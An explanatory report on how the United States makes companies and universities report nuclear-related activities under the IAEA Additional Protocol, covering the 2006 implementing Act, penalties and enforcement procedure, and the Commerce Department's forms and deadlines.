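# How the United States makes companies report under the Additional Protocol, and what this offers for AI declarations

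## What did the United States promise to declare, and why does it need companies to report?

The Additional Protocol is a nuclear inspection agreement that the United States made with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear activity to weapons. The United States sends the IAEA a yearly account of certain civil nuclear activities on its territory, from uranium mining to the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit some of the places where they take place. The two parties signed the agreement on 12 June 1998, and it entered into force on 6 January 2009. Private companies and universities carry out much of the activity, so a 2006 federal statute and 2008 regulations require them to report it to the government, which then reports to the IAEA.

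### Safeguards that the United States did not owe

The Protocol supplements an older agreement on safeguards, the IAEA's accounting and inspection measures for nuclear material and activities. Safeguards began as bookkeeping, in which a state declares how much nuclear material it holds and how that material moves, and the IAEA independently checks the figures to see that none has gone to a forbidden use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made safeguards compulsory for most of its members. The five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France) keep their weapons but must not transfer them or help others acquire them. The other members, the non-nuclear-weapon states, give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

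Several industrial countries without nuclear weapons disliked this arrangement. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and might expose trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states faced neither risk, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008). In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civil nuclear facilities to the IAEA as well, except where national security prevented it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) that the offer was critical in getting countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the NPT.

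The United States and the IAEA signed a formal agreement based on Johnson's pledge in November 1977, and it took effect on 9 December 1980. Officials call it the Voluntary Offer. The United States draws up a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA may select any of them for inspection, or none. The list started with more than 200 facilities and had passed 250 by 2004. In more than two decades the IAEA had inspected 18 of them, and never more than five in one year. The agency stopped inspecting in 1993 for lack of money. It resumed in 1994 because the United States asked it to monitor several tons of weapons-usable material that the military no longer needed, and agreed to pay for the work.

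Susan Burk, then acting assistant secretary of state, told the committee in 2004 that inspections in the United States serve a political purpose and do not aim to uncover illicit activity. She said they show that the United States supports the system and that American industry bears a fair share of its burden.

### Iraq and the Model Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. It included a covert plant for enriching uranium, a process that can produce weapons material, next to a declared facility where the IAEA had applied safeguards for years. According to Burk, the inspectors missed the plant because their mandate was limited, not because they overlooked an accounting error. The IAEA's member states had asked it only to make sure that declared material stayed where it belonged, and inspectors had no right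 to enter the other buildings. The accounts could therefore balance even though they left out undeclared material.

The member states reviewed the system, and a negotiating committee met 55 times in 1996 and 1997 to agree on a new text. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the text in 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, a template that each state can adopt to supplement its own safeguards agreement.

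The Model Protocol added to material accounting by requiring states to describe things that a secret weapons programme would need but that the older accounts did not cover: uranium before it is pure enough for fuel, factories that make enrichment equipment, research that involves no nuclear material, and every building on the site of a nuclear facility. The IAEA can then compare one state's declaration with another's. If one government declares the export of specialised equipment and the buyer's government cannot confirm the import, the IAEA can ask both to explain. Burk pointed out that regulators in the two countries would have to collude to hide the sale.

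The Model Protocol also widened the inspectors' right to visit, called complementary access. Burk gave the example of the Iraqi nuclear site Tuwaitha, where, with a protocol in force, inspectors already there could have demanded entry to other buildings within as little as two hours. But the IAEA may not set out to verify the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The negotiators judged that checking everything would be too expensive and too burdensome for the inspected parties, so inspectors rely on spot checks and follow up inconsistencies.

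Inspectors had little to discover under the new rules in the United States, which openly has undeclared nuclear activities. Yet many non-nuclear-weapon states urged it to accept the rules too, and they revived the old commercial argument. Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told the committee that many governments had tried to weaken the text because of its intrusiveness and its cost to industry, which they said would put them at a disadvantage to the United States. The United States overcame the objection by promising to accept the whole Model Protocol. It added only a national security exclusion, which lets it withhold activities of direct national security significance, and a related right to control what inspectors see. The U.S. Congress later recorded in the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* that American implementation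 "is not required and is completely voluntary".

It is harder to say how much the American example influenced other states. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Powell, 2002), a letter from the secretary of state to the president, called the American signature a significant factor in many states' early decision to accept the protocol, and noted that 61 states had signed by the end of March 2002. But Powell was making the case for ratification, and the count does not show why any of those states signed. By March 2004, 39 states had protocols in force; by January 2009, 89 did, including the United States. The American promise may well have helped to secure a strong text in 1997, but dozens of governments brought their protocols into force without waiting for the United States to ratify.

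### What the United States declares

Article 2 of the Additional Protocol requires the United States to provide information. The table below condenses the full list of required information given in the analysis of the articles that accompanied Powell's letter. The national security exclusion applies to every row.

| Kind of activity | What the declaration covers |
|---|---|
| Research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, without nuclear material | General description and location |
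| Manufacture, assembly or construction of listed nuclear-related items | Scale of operations at each location |
| Uranium mines; uranium and thorium concentration plants | Location, operating status, capacity and production |
| Uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Holdings, imports and exports above set quantities |
| Listed nuclear equipment and non-nuclear material | Exports and imports |
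| Sites of nuclear facilities | General description of each building |
| Nuclear material exempt from safeguards, and certain waste no longer under them | Information on the material; location or further processing of the waste |
| National fuel-cycle plans | General plans for the next ten years |

The government already knows some of this, such as its own ten-year plans and the research it pays for, but it doesn't directly know a private factory's output. The manufacturing row covers, for example, centrifuge rotor tubes, diffusion barriers, zirconium tubes, nuclear-grade graphite and reactor control rods. A company can make rotor tubes without handling any uranium, so it may have no dealings with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates licensed civil nuclear facilities and materials.

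The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department better known for export controls, covers that gap with its Additional Protocol Regulations (APR). The regulations apply to activities that take place outside certain government locations and that neither the NRC nor the U.S. states that regulate under agreements with it already oversee. According to BIS, the rules exist because the government must collect reports from industry and other persons to obtain the information it needs for the American declaration.

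### Why a treaty was not enough

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between the United States and the IAEA. It does not give US officials the power to demand figures from a company, such as one that makes graphite. Burk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that three groups of provisions were "not self-implementing": those on declarations of civil nuclear activities and related industry, on restricting the disclosure of information, and on IAEA access to locations. Each needed legislation before it could have effect inside the country. Congress passed that legislation as the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act (the Act), Title II of the 2006 law.

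In some cases, Article 2 allows for a government's weaker control over private parties. The United States must provide information on fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls. For private research on enrichment, on reprocessing spent fuel or on certain kinds of waste, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to do so. Article 2 makes no such allowance for private manufacturers and mines, so if one of them did not report, the United States would fall short of its promise, however hard its officials had tried.

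American law requires companies and universities to send *reports* to the US government, and the Protocol requires the US government to send *declarations* to the IAEA. BIS receives and compiles the reports, and other departments add information about the activities under their own authority. Under the plan that Esper described in 2004, every agency would enter its data in a reporting system at the Commerce Department, and the Defense Department would review the draft declarations for anything sensitive.

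The first declaration was due 180 days after the Protocol took effect, and an update is due by 15 May each year. Exports of listed equipment must be reported quarterly, within 60 days of the end of each quarter, according to a 2021 Department of Energy summary of the Model Protocol.

If the IAEA wants something clarified, it asks the US government, and BIS then asks the company. The company is responsible to BIS for its report, and the government is responsible to the IAEA for the declaration. The report and the declaration may differ because officials combine information from many sources and may leave out anything the national security exclusion covers, even if a company reported it fully and correctly.

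### Ten years from signature to entry into force

The Protocol would take effect only when the United States told the IAEA that it had met its own legal requirements, so the United States government controlled the date. It had good reason to wait, because notification would start the 180-day clock for the first declaration, and a government that ratified first and legislated afterwards could easily have missed that deadline. Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, assured the senators that the administration would not let the Protocol enter into force until it was fully prepared. Peter Lichtenbaum of the Commerce Department added that his department would first publish its final regulations, so that industry had time to understand its obligations.

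That required a good deal of work before ratification, and several agencies had to agree on it. The National Security Council staff led a group from the State, Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy departments, the NRC and the Central Intelligence Agency. President George W. Bush sent the Protocol to the Senate on 9 May 2002, almost four years after the United States signed it. The bill to implement it took another eighteen months. Kucia's *Bush Sends IAEA Legislation to Hill; Pentagon Objections Overcome* attributes that delay to the Pentagon, citing unnamed administration and congressional sources. Pentagon officials worried about inspections at facilities that held weapons-related material, and the agencies then struggled to agree on a bill that would give the administration authority to inspect private facilities.

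The treaty met little resistance in the Senate. The committee approved it by 19 votes to 0 on 4 March 2004, and the full Senate gave its consent on 31 March, with conditions that mostly concerned national security. The implementing bill, which had to pass both houses, took longer. Cowden found in *Congress Appears in No Rush to Pass Additional Protocol Implementing Legislation* that the bill was held up in a Senate committee while numerous other committees in both chambers took an interest. Bush signed the Act on 18 December 2006, more than two and a half years after the Senate's consent, as part of a law mainly about nuclear trade with India.

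Executive Order 13458 followed on 4 February 2008. BIS proposed its regulations on 25 July, received comments from one respondent, and issued the final APR on 31 October. Companies' first reports were due on 1 December, five weeks before the Protocol bound the United States to declare anything.

According to *Statement by Press Secretary Dana Perino* (Perino, 2009), Bush signed the instrument of ratification on 30 December 2008, and the American mission in Vienna deposited it a week later, on 6 January 2009. The protocol entered into force the same day, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*. All five nuclear-weapon states now had protocols, and the United States had until 5 July to deliver its first declaration.

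## What does the 2006 Act require of private parties, and how is it enforced?

The Act gives the president power to have federal agencies write the rules on what companies must report. It makes willfully disobeying those rules unlawful and sets the penalty. The Act itself does not list the reportable activities or set a form, threshold or filing deadline, so a company's duty to report comes from the regulations.

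### A duty that agencies write

Section 211 lets the president carry out the Act and the Additional Protocol. He must issue an executive order naming the agencies that will "issue or amend and enforce regulations" for that purpose. Congress suggested six, among them the Commerce Department and the NRC, but let him choose others.

Section 241 then makes three kinds of conduct unlawful. Nobody may willfully fail or refuse to:

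- establish or maintain a record that the regulations require;
- submit a report, notice or other information that they require;
- let the government see or copy a record as they require.

Each offence depends on a regulation, so a company could not commit one until an agency had written the rules. For companies under the Commerce Department's authority, the rules took 22 months, from December 2006, when Bush signed the Act, to October 2008, when the department issued the APR.

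This method lets agency officials change a form or a deadline without going back to Congress, which took more than eight years after the Protocol was signed to pass the Act. But it also lets them decide which omissions can send someone to prison. The Act limits them only in general terms, by requiring their regulations to implement the Act and the Protocol. If a rule demanded information that neither calls for, a company could argue in court that the rule was invalid.

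Congress went into far more detail about inspectors' visits. It specified what the written notice to a company must contain and which kinds of business data are normally off limits, and it set rules on consent and warrants.

Section 241 does not mention false or incomplete reports, but a company must submit its report "in accordance with" the regulations. A report that leaves out half a factory's output arguably does not meet that requirement. The Act's warrant provisions support this reading. They allow a search where there is probable cause to believe that reported information is "incorrect or incomplete", and they treat that as a violation.

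### How the text joined the India bill

On 3 April 2006, Senator Richard Lugar reported S. 2489, the U.S. Senate's *U.S. Additional Protocol Implementation Act* (2006), from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The bill already contained the delegation to the president, the three offences, the $25,000 maximum civil penalty and the five-year prison term, in nearly the same words as the final law.

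On 20 July Lugar reported a second bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3709* (2006). Title I allowed nuclear exports to India that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 would otherwise have restricted, and Title II implemented the Additional Protocol. The House passed its own India bill, H.R. 5682, on 26 July. On 16 November the Senate amended that bill and passed it in place of S. 3709. Both chambers agreed to a compromise text on 8 December, and Bush signed it on 18 December. S. 2489 never became law on its own, but the implementing text became law within five months of being added to the India bill.

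Most of what Congress added restrained the government and the IAEA. The final law opens with findings that American participation is voluntary, and it has subtitles on protecting national security information and on reports to Congress. S. 2489 had none of these. Congress also tightened the conditions for environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect material such as dust or soil to look for traces of nuclear work. It specified that setting a good example for other countries would not be reason enough to allow sampling in the United States.

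The duties and penalties for companies did not change in substance between April and December. Judging by the two texts, lawmakers worried more about what the executive branch might tell the IAEA than about the reports companies would have to give the government.

### Who counts as a "person"

Section 241 applies to "any person", which section 203 defines broadly. The term covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, firms, associations, trusts, estates, and public and private institutions, and therefore universities. It also covers U.S. states and their subdivisions, foreign governments and their agencies, and any "other entity located in the United States". For this purpose, the United States includes its territories and possessions, its territorial sea, and its civil aircraft and ships.

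The definition of "person" has no exemption for small firms, non-profit bodies or foreign owners, and it does not require a nuclear licence. It covers both a state university laboratory and a two-person machine shop. The regulations require reports only from those who carry out listed activities, and they cannot avoid the duty by choosing a different legal form.

Federal agencies do not appear in the definition. The president can direct most of them without threatening them with fines.

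### How Executive Order 13458 divides the work

In *Executive Order 13458* of 4 February 2008, President George W. Bush instructed the secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, the attorney general, the NRC and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate" to issue and enforce whatever rules are necessary. The order has only five short sections and does not specify which companies each agency regulates.

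The order authorizes the Commerce Department to obtain and carry out search warrants for visits to places covered by its regulations, with the attorney general's help where necessary. It makes the State Department responsible for sending Congress the notices that the Act requires. All of this work depends on available funds, and private parties gain no right to sue the government over how it applies the order.

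The agencies' regulations supply the missing boundaries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the NRC were to issue rules. Commerce draws its authority to do so from both the Act and the executive order (*15 C.F.R. § 781.5*). Its rules exclude activities under NRC oversight and locations that belong to the Energy, Defense and State departments or the Central Intelligence Agency, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile (2008), a website that republishes federal regulations. The NRC's amendments took effect on 23 December 2008, two weeks before the Protocol entered into force, according to its *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

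One owner may therefore have to deal with two agencies. Suppose a company runs a fuel plant under an NRC licence and, in another town, a workshop that makes reactor control rods and does not need an NRC licence. It would follow the NRC's rules for the plant and BIS's rules for the workshop.

### Fines, prison and court orders

The Act sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation of section 241. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum to $39,106, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. That figure took effect on 15 January 2025 (eCFR, *Effective date of adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*) and remained unchanged in 2026. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a lapse in government funding had left it without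 price data for October 2025, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

BIS's enforcement rules still print the old $25,000. A company that reads only those rules will underestimate the maximum by more than a third.

The same maximum applies to a person who willfully obstructs a visit by inspectors, but each day of obstruction is a separate violation. A company that kept inspectors out for ten days could owe $391,060. Congress did not make each day a report is late a separate violation, so a company that files a report ten months late appears to face a single maximum for that report. It could commit several violations by missing several reports.

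The bureau that collects these penalties can impose more than nine times as much under the Export Controls Act of 2018, where the listed maximum is $374,474 per violation.

The criminal penalties are heavier. A person who violates section 241 or obstructs a visit can go to prison for up to five years, pay a fine under the general federal criminal code, or both. The government may seek these penalties in addition to a civil penalty or instead of one. Only the attorney general and the Justice Department can bring or settle a criminal case, so a company's settlement with BIS does not resolve its criminal liability.

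Section 243 also lets the head of a designated agency ask a federal district court to stop a violation, or to compel any action that the Act or the Protocol requires. This power may matter most in practice, because a fine does not give the government the missing information it needs for its declaration to the IAEA.

### From a letter to a court of appeals

The Act outlines the civil procedure, and eCFR's *Part 785—Enforcement* (2008), part of the APR, adds the details. The table lists the main stages of a contested case.

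| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent to charge | BIS tells the company that it has investigated and invites it to discuss a settlement | BIS sets a date in the letter |
| Notice of violation and assessment | BIS states the alleged violations, the essential facts and the maximum penalty | None |
| Request for a hearing | The company asks for a hearing in writing | 15 days after it receives the notice |
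| Answer | The company admits or denies each allegation | 30 days after its request |
| Hearing | An administrative law judge hears both sides and recommends a decision | At least 30 days' notice of the hearing |
| Agency decision | The commerce secretary or another designated official may change or cancel the decision, which otherwise becomes final | 60 days |
| Appeal | The company petitions a federal court of appeals | 30 days |

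A company that does not request a hearing in time loses its right to contest the charges, and any allegation it fails to deny counts as admitted. One section of the regulations gives the company 15 business days to request a hearing, but another refers to 15 calendar days and forbids any extension. The Act specifies only "15 days", so a careful lawyer would count calendar days.

An administrative law judge works within the executive branch, not the federal courts. Hearings take place in private in Washington unless the judge finds good cause to do otherwise. Witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination, but the courts' rules of evidence do not apply. The judge can order witnesses to attend and documents to be handed over. If papers are classified or sensitive, the judge may have one side prepare a summary for the other that leaves out the sensitive content.

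BIS has to prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the violation more likely than not occurred. If it succeeds, the judge sets the penalty after weighing the gravity of the violation, the company's record and its ability to pay. The Act also requires the judge to consider how culpable the company was and whether it had an internal compliance programme. The regulations omit these two factors, but the statute still binds the judge, so a company that made a serious effort to comply can ask for a lower penalty.

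The two sides can settle at any point while the case is before the judge, if the assistant secretary for export enforcement approves. A company that loses normally has 30 days to pay. If it doesn't pay, the government can sue, and the district court may not reconsider whether the penalty was justified. The government can also subtract the penalty from money it owes the company, which makes it easy to collect from a federal contractor.

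### What "willfully" demands of the government

All of this applies only to willful violations. Part 785 follows the Act in using "willfully" for every offence and for both civil and criminal penalties. Neither text defines the word. In criminal cases, American courts usually take it to mean that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. In civil cases, they have often accepted reckless disregard of a legal duty as well. An honest oversight is not a willful violation under either reading.

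To penalise a company for a missing report, BIS would have to show that the company carried out a reportable activity and willfully failed to report it. BIS may be able to prove the activity from business records and the missing report from its own files. Willfulness is much harder to prove against a small graphite manufacturer that has no nuclear licence and has never heard of the Additional Protocol.

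If BIS sent that company a letter explaining its duty and the company ignored it, the company could no longer easily plead ignorance. Telling companies about the rules therefore also makes the rules easier to enforce, whether or not BIS intends this. BIS emphasised cooperation in a press release of 5 November 2008, in which Christopher Wall, the assistant secretary for export administration, promised to work with affected companies and research institutions to establish their compliance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008).

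The government may not need to prove willfulness to obtain a missing report, because the clause of section 243 on compelling action does not mention it. On its face, the clause would allow a court to order a company to file a report it had left out by mistake, even though the court could not penalise the company for the mistake.

The Act requires willfulness for both a civil penalty and a prison sentence. The two differ in the standard of proof, since prosecutors seeking a prison sentence must prove willfulness beyond reasonable doubt.

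### The chemical weapons law as a comparison

BIS enforces similar duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. That convention also relies on declarations and international inspections. The offences in the chemical weapons regulations are nearly identical to those in the APR. Under both, a person may not willfully refuse entry, obstruct an inspection, fail to keep required records, withhold a required report or prevent officials from copying records. The similar wording suggests that the drafters of the 2006 Act worked from the 1998 law.

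The 2006 Act did not keep the chemical weapons law's penalties, and on paper it treats a missing report as a more serious crime. The longest prison term under the 2006 Act is five years, which makes the offence a felony. For the chemical weapons offences it is one year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which makes them misdemeanours. The chemical weapons rule also applies only to a person who "knowingly violates the Act by willfully failing" to comply (*15 C.F.R. § 719.2*). The 2006 Act has no separate requirement of knowledge, although courts may read one into "willfully".

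The civil penalties differ less consistently. The chemical weapons law has two maximums, now $48,119 and $9,624, while the 2006 Act has one, $39,106. The chemical weapons rules also allow BIS to deny export privileges to someone convicted under the federal criminal ban on chemical weapons. Part 785 contains no comparable sanction, though losing its exports could hurt a company that sells abroad far more than a fine.

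### Where a penalty would appear

The BIS website should show whether the bureau has ever imposed a civil penalty under the Act. Part 785 requires the bureau to post notices of violation, companies' answers, settlement agreements, decisions and orders on its Freedom of Information Act page. Once a case is over, its full record is available on request, except for any parts the judge has restricted. Any criminal prosecution would appear in federal court records.

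A published penalty would show that BIS had found a violator and had either proved willfulness or obtained a settlement. A page with no penalties would be harder to interpret. The list of documents for publication does not include letters of intent to charge, so the page would not show a company that received one and persuaded BIS to drop the matter. It also would not show a company that filed late after a telephone call.

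A lack of cases could therefore mean that companies comply, that BIS prefers persuasion to penalties, or that some companies have never reported and BIS has never found them. Part 785 invites anyone who learns of a violation to notify the bureau's Office of Export Enforcement but does not require them to, and a competitor or former employee would first have to know that the company had a duty to report.

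## Who must report to the Commerce Department, what must they say, and when?

Whether a company must report to BIS depends on where it works and what it does. BIS's rules apply everywhere in the United States except at locations that certain other agencies oversee. Where the rules apply, companies must report three activities each year: some research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps that turn ore into reactor fuel and deal with the fuel after use), the manufacture of listed items, and uranium mining. They must report imports only when the IAEA asks about them.

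### Where BIS's authority ends

*U.S. Additional Protocol*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) web page for companies, lists who is outside BIS's rules. The rules do not cover licensees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or of Agreement States, the U.S. states that regulate under agreements with the NRC. They also do not cover certain government locations, such as the Energy Department's.

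A government location is one that an agency operates, directly or through a contractor, on property it owns or leases. This covers the national laboratories that universities and companies run for the Energy Department. It does not cover property that an agency owns but leases to a private organisation, if the tenant can decide what to do there, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of terms used in the Additional Protocol Regulations (APR)*. A start-up that rents a workshop from the Energy Department and decides how to use it would therefore report to BIS, unless it needed an NRC licence.

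NRC licence holders must also report. They follow the NRC's rules, but they fill in forms that BIS designed and send them to BIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* (2023), which justifies the collection to OMB, explains that the two agencies agreed to this so that one office would receive everything. Whether a company falls under the NRC or BIS determines which rules it follows and which agency accompanies inspectors if they visit.

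Exports are an exception to this division by location, because an exporter of listed nuclear equipment now follows the NRC's rules even if its factory has no NRC licence. BIS's draft rules of July 2008 would have required companies to report these exports. The only outside commenter feared that such reports could disclose the internal components of enrichment equipment. BIS answered that the NRC had authority over these exports, and it removed the requirement from its final rules to avoid confusion. Exporters still send the form to BIS, which said in 2008 that it would process these reports without reviewing their substance.

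### Two handbooks and 34 forms

BIS publishes two handbooks. The one for locations has numbered forms, and the one for the sites of nuclear facilities that the IAEA has selected for safeguards has lettered forms. Most forms appear in both.

| Subject | Locations | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | AP-1 | AP-A |
| Contact information | AP-2 | AP-B |
| Buildings on the site | – | AP-C |
| Research with US government involvement | AP-3 | AP-D |
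| Research without US government involvement | AP-4 | AP-E |
| Listed manufacturing, assembly and construction | AP-5 | AP-F |
| Uranium hard-rock mines | AP-6 | – |
| Concentration plants | AP-7 | AP-G |
| Holdings of impure uranium and thorium | AP-8 | AP-H |
| Imports and exports of impure uranium and thorium | AP-9 | AP-I |
| Holdings of material exempt from safeguards | AP-10 | AP-J |
| Location of material no longer under safeguards | AP-11 | AP-K |
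| Processing of waste no longer under safeguards | AP-12 | AP-L |
| Exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material | AP-13 | AP-M |
| Imports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material | AP-14 | AP-N |
| Supplemental information | AP-15 | AP-O |
| Continuation sheet | AP-16 | AP-P |
| No changes | AP-17 | AP-Q |

A company that deals only with the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs forms AP-1 to AP-6 and AP-14 to AP-17. The forms in between cover nuclear material and exports, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles. There was nothing to record on some of them in 2023, when BIS noted that the United States had no nuclear material exempt from IAEA safeguards and no high-level waste on which safeguards had ended.

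Form AP-C, which covers buildings, applies only to sites and has no equivalent for locations. The operator of a selected site must provide a map and describe each building, its use, and its contents if they aren't obvious from its use. The NRC already had this information for the building that holds the nuclear material, but not for the rest of the site. In Iraq before 1991, an inspector would have needed to look at the rest of the site.

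Each location form covers one place, so a company with reportable work at factories in two different towns has two reportable locations. BIS gives each location a reporting code after the first report. The owner, operator or a senior manager of the location is responsible for filing. The company must also name a person who can answer questions about the report, and one whom BIS can reach at any hour if inspectors ask to visit. An alternate may share this on-call duty.

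### Research without nuclear material

The regulations define fuel-cycle research as work specifically related to "any process or system development aspect" of the following:

- converting nuclear material, for example into a gas that a plant can enrich;
- enriching it;
- making nuclear fuel;
- reactors;
- critical facilities, which are low-power assemblies for studying chain reactions;
- reprocessing spent fuel;
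- processing intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233.

Repackaging such waste, or preparing it for storage without separating its elements, does not count.

Section 783.1 of the APR exempts much ordinary science from reporting, including theoretical and basic research and research on medical, agricultural, hydrological and industrial uses of radioactive isotopes. It also exempts research on health and environmental effects and on better maintenance. Research on the safe operation of fuel-cycle equipment must be reported, though a company might easily mistake it for exempt maintenance research.

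The duty to report to BIS covers only research that does not involve nuclear material, which the regulations define as certain forms of uranium, thorium or plutonium. A team can develop a centrifuge for years using a harmless substitute gas, and the work would not appear in the older nuclear material accounts.

The duty to report also depends on the government's role in the research. If the US government funds, specifically authorises or controls the research, or someone carries it out on the government's behalf, work on any stage on the list must be reported on Form AP-3. If the government has no such role, only work on enrichment, reprocessing or the separation of waste must be reported, on Form AP-4. A start-up that designs a reactor with its investors' money and no nuclear material therefore has nothing to report, but if it accepts an Energy Department grant for the same design, it must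 file an AP-3.

The Protocol is lenient towards the United States over private research, but a private laboratory has the same deadline as a government contractor and faces the same maximum penalty for willfully ignoring it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks researchers only for a general description of the work and its location, not for technical details or results. BIS said in 2023 that no other federal collection gathered information from the public on research of this kind that the government did not fund, such as the development of enrichment technology. The Energy Department and the NRC kept records of the research they paid for, but these were not complete enough for the declaration.

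The AP-4 therefore closes a gap, although very few people file it. For 2022, BIS received 30 AP-3 forms and one AP-4 from its locations, and NRC licensees filed no reports on private research. Little private enrichment research without nuclear material may have taken place that year, or some researchers may not have known they had to report it.

### Fifteen kinds of manufacturing

The manufacturing duty depends on the product. A company has to file AP-5 if it carries out any of 15 activities, which fall roughly into three groups:

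- **For enrichment:** centrifuge rotor tubes and whole centrifuges, diffusion barriers, laser-based systems, electromagnetic separators, separation columns and extraction equipment, aerodynamic nozzles and vortex tubes, and uranium plasma systems.
- **For reactors:** zirconium tubes, heavy water and deuterium, nuclear-grade graphite, and control rods.
- **For spent fuel:** transport and storage flasks, machines that chop used fuel, tanks shaped or built to prevent a chain reaction, and hot cells.

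Several entries include measurements, so an engineer can often tell whether a product counts from its specifications. A centrifuge rotor tube has walls no thicker than 12 millimetres and a diameter between 75 and 400 millimetres, and is made of a very strong, light material such as a special steel, an aluminium alloy or a fibre composite. A hot cell, a shielded room where people handle radioactive objects by remote control, counts if it has a volume of at least six cubic metres and its walls block at least as much radiation as half a metre of dense concrete.

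Graphite shows why the exact wording matters. On the list of imports and exports, graphite counts only if it is for a reactor and more than 30 metric tons go to one country within 12 months. The manufacturing list has neither condition and requires only high purity (better than five parts per million of boron equivalent) and a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. Read literally, it covers a company that makes a small batch of such graphite for customers outside the nuclear industry.

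AP-5 covers the scale of operations. In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the information "need not be detailed" and listed the organisation's name, its location, a brief description of operations and estimated annual production. By 2023 the bureau's list also included estimated production capacity. Capacity can matter more to the IAEA than output, since a half-idle factory could raise production without new equipment.

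### Uranium mines

BIS covers hard-rock mines, where miners dig solid uranium ore from open pits or underground, and plants that concentrate ore by physical means. The NRC does not collect information on hard-rock mines. It licenses the other common mining method, in which operators dissolve uranium in the ground and pump the liquid to the surface.

The operator of a mine uses Form AP-6 to report the mine's location, status, annual capacity and current annual production. The status may be operating, suspended (no production, but the mine could resume) or closed-down (the mine or its infrastructure can no longer operate). The operator reports a closure once and then stops reporting. Mines that had closed before 2008 were never reported, but an operator who reopens one has to report it.

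The government's declaration to the IAEA gives each mine's location, status and capacity. Operators also report their production to the government, but the declaration gives only the national total. The government passes on an individual mine's figure only if the IAEA asks for it.

Other federal agencies also gather data on mining, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it needs a separate form because the existing surveys leave out some permanently closed mines, which the declaration needs to cover. For example, the Mine Safety and Health Administration records names, addresses and status every quarter, but BIS found that its data omit abandoned and decommissioned mines.

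### Imports on request, exports every quarter

An importer of listed equipment, such as a reactor pressure vessel, does not routinely have to report it to BIS. If the IAEA wants to confirm that a shipment arrived, it asks the US government, and BIS writes to the importer. The importer then has 30 calendar days to send AP-14 with the certification and contact forms.

Exporters must report without being asked. They send Form AP-13 to BIS within 15 days of the end of each quarter, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains. The form lists the item, its quantity, the date of export and where in the receiving country it is meant to be used. The government must tell the IAEA within 60 days of the end of the quarter, which gives officials about 45 days after the exporters' deadline.

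BIS does not require companies to file routine import reports, because the IAEA can start from the exporting country's declaration and the reports would mostly repeat what the exporter had already provided.

### From 31 January to 15 May

Apart from exports, companies can owe BIS six types of report. The table gives their deadlines.

| Report | When a company owes it | Deadline | Forms |
|---|---|---|---|
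| Initial Report | It began a reportable activity at a location that has not reported it before | 31 January of the next year | AP-1, AP-2 and the form for the activity |
| Annual Update Report | The activity continued with changes, or ended | 31 January of the next year | The same as for the Initial Report |
| No Changes Report | The activity continued and nothing changed | 31 January of the next year | AP-17 |
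| Amended Report | It found an error or omission, its contacts or ownership changed, or BIS asked for corrections after an inspectors' visit | 30 days | AP-1 and any other form that applies |
| Import Confirmation Report | The IAEA asked about an import | 30 days after BIS's notice | AP-1, AP-2 and AP-14 |
| Supplemental Information Report | The IAEA asked for clarification of something in the declaration | 15 days after BIS's notice | AP-1, AP-2 and AP-15 |

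BIS uses the postmark date to decide whether a report is on time. A company that has already reported a location can add a new activity there to the location's Annual Update Report instead of filing a separate Initial Report. A company should use Form AP-17 for a No Changes Report. The table of deadlines in the 2008 rules and both lists of forms give AP-17, but another part of the rules names AP-16, which is the continuation sheet.

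A company may file a No Changes Report only if nothing has changed except the certifying official and the dates. This suits research projects better than factories, whose production figures rarely stay the same from one year to the next.

The January deadline gives the government fifteen weeks to prepare the annual declaration it must send the IAEA by 15 May. In that time several agencies review the whole document, and according to the NRC it also goes to Congress for review.

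Because companies report yearly, the information is old by the time the IAEA receives it. If a laboratory starts enrichment research on 2 January 2027, its first report is due on 31 January 2028, and the IAEA may not learn of the work until 15 May 2028, more than 16 months after it began. A ten-month project could finish before BIS knew about it. The reports can therefore show over time what a country's industry does, but they would be a poor way to learn of a sudden change.

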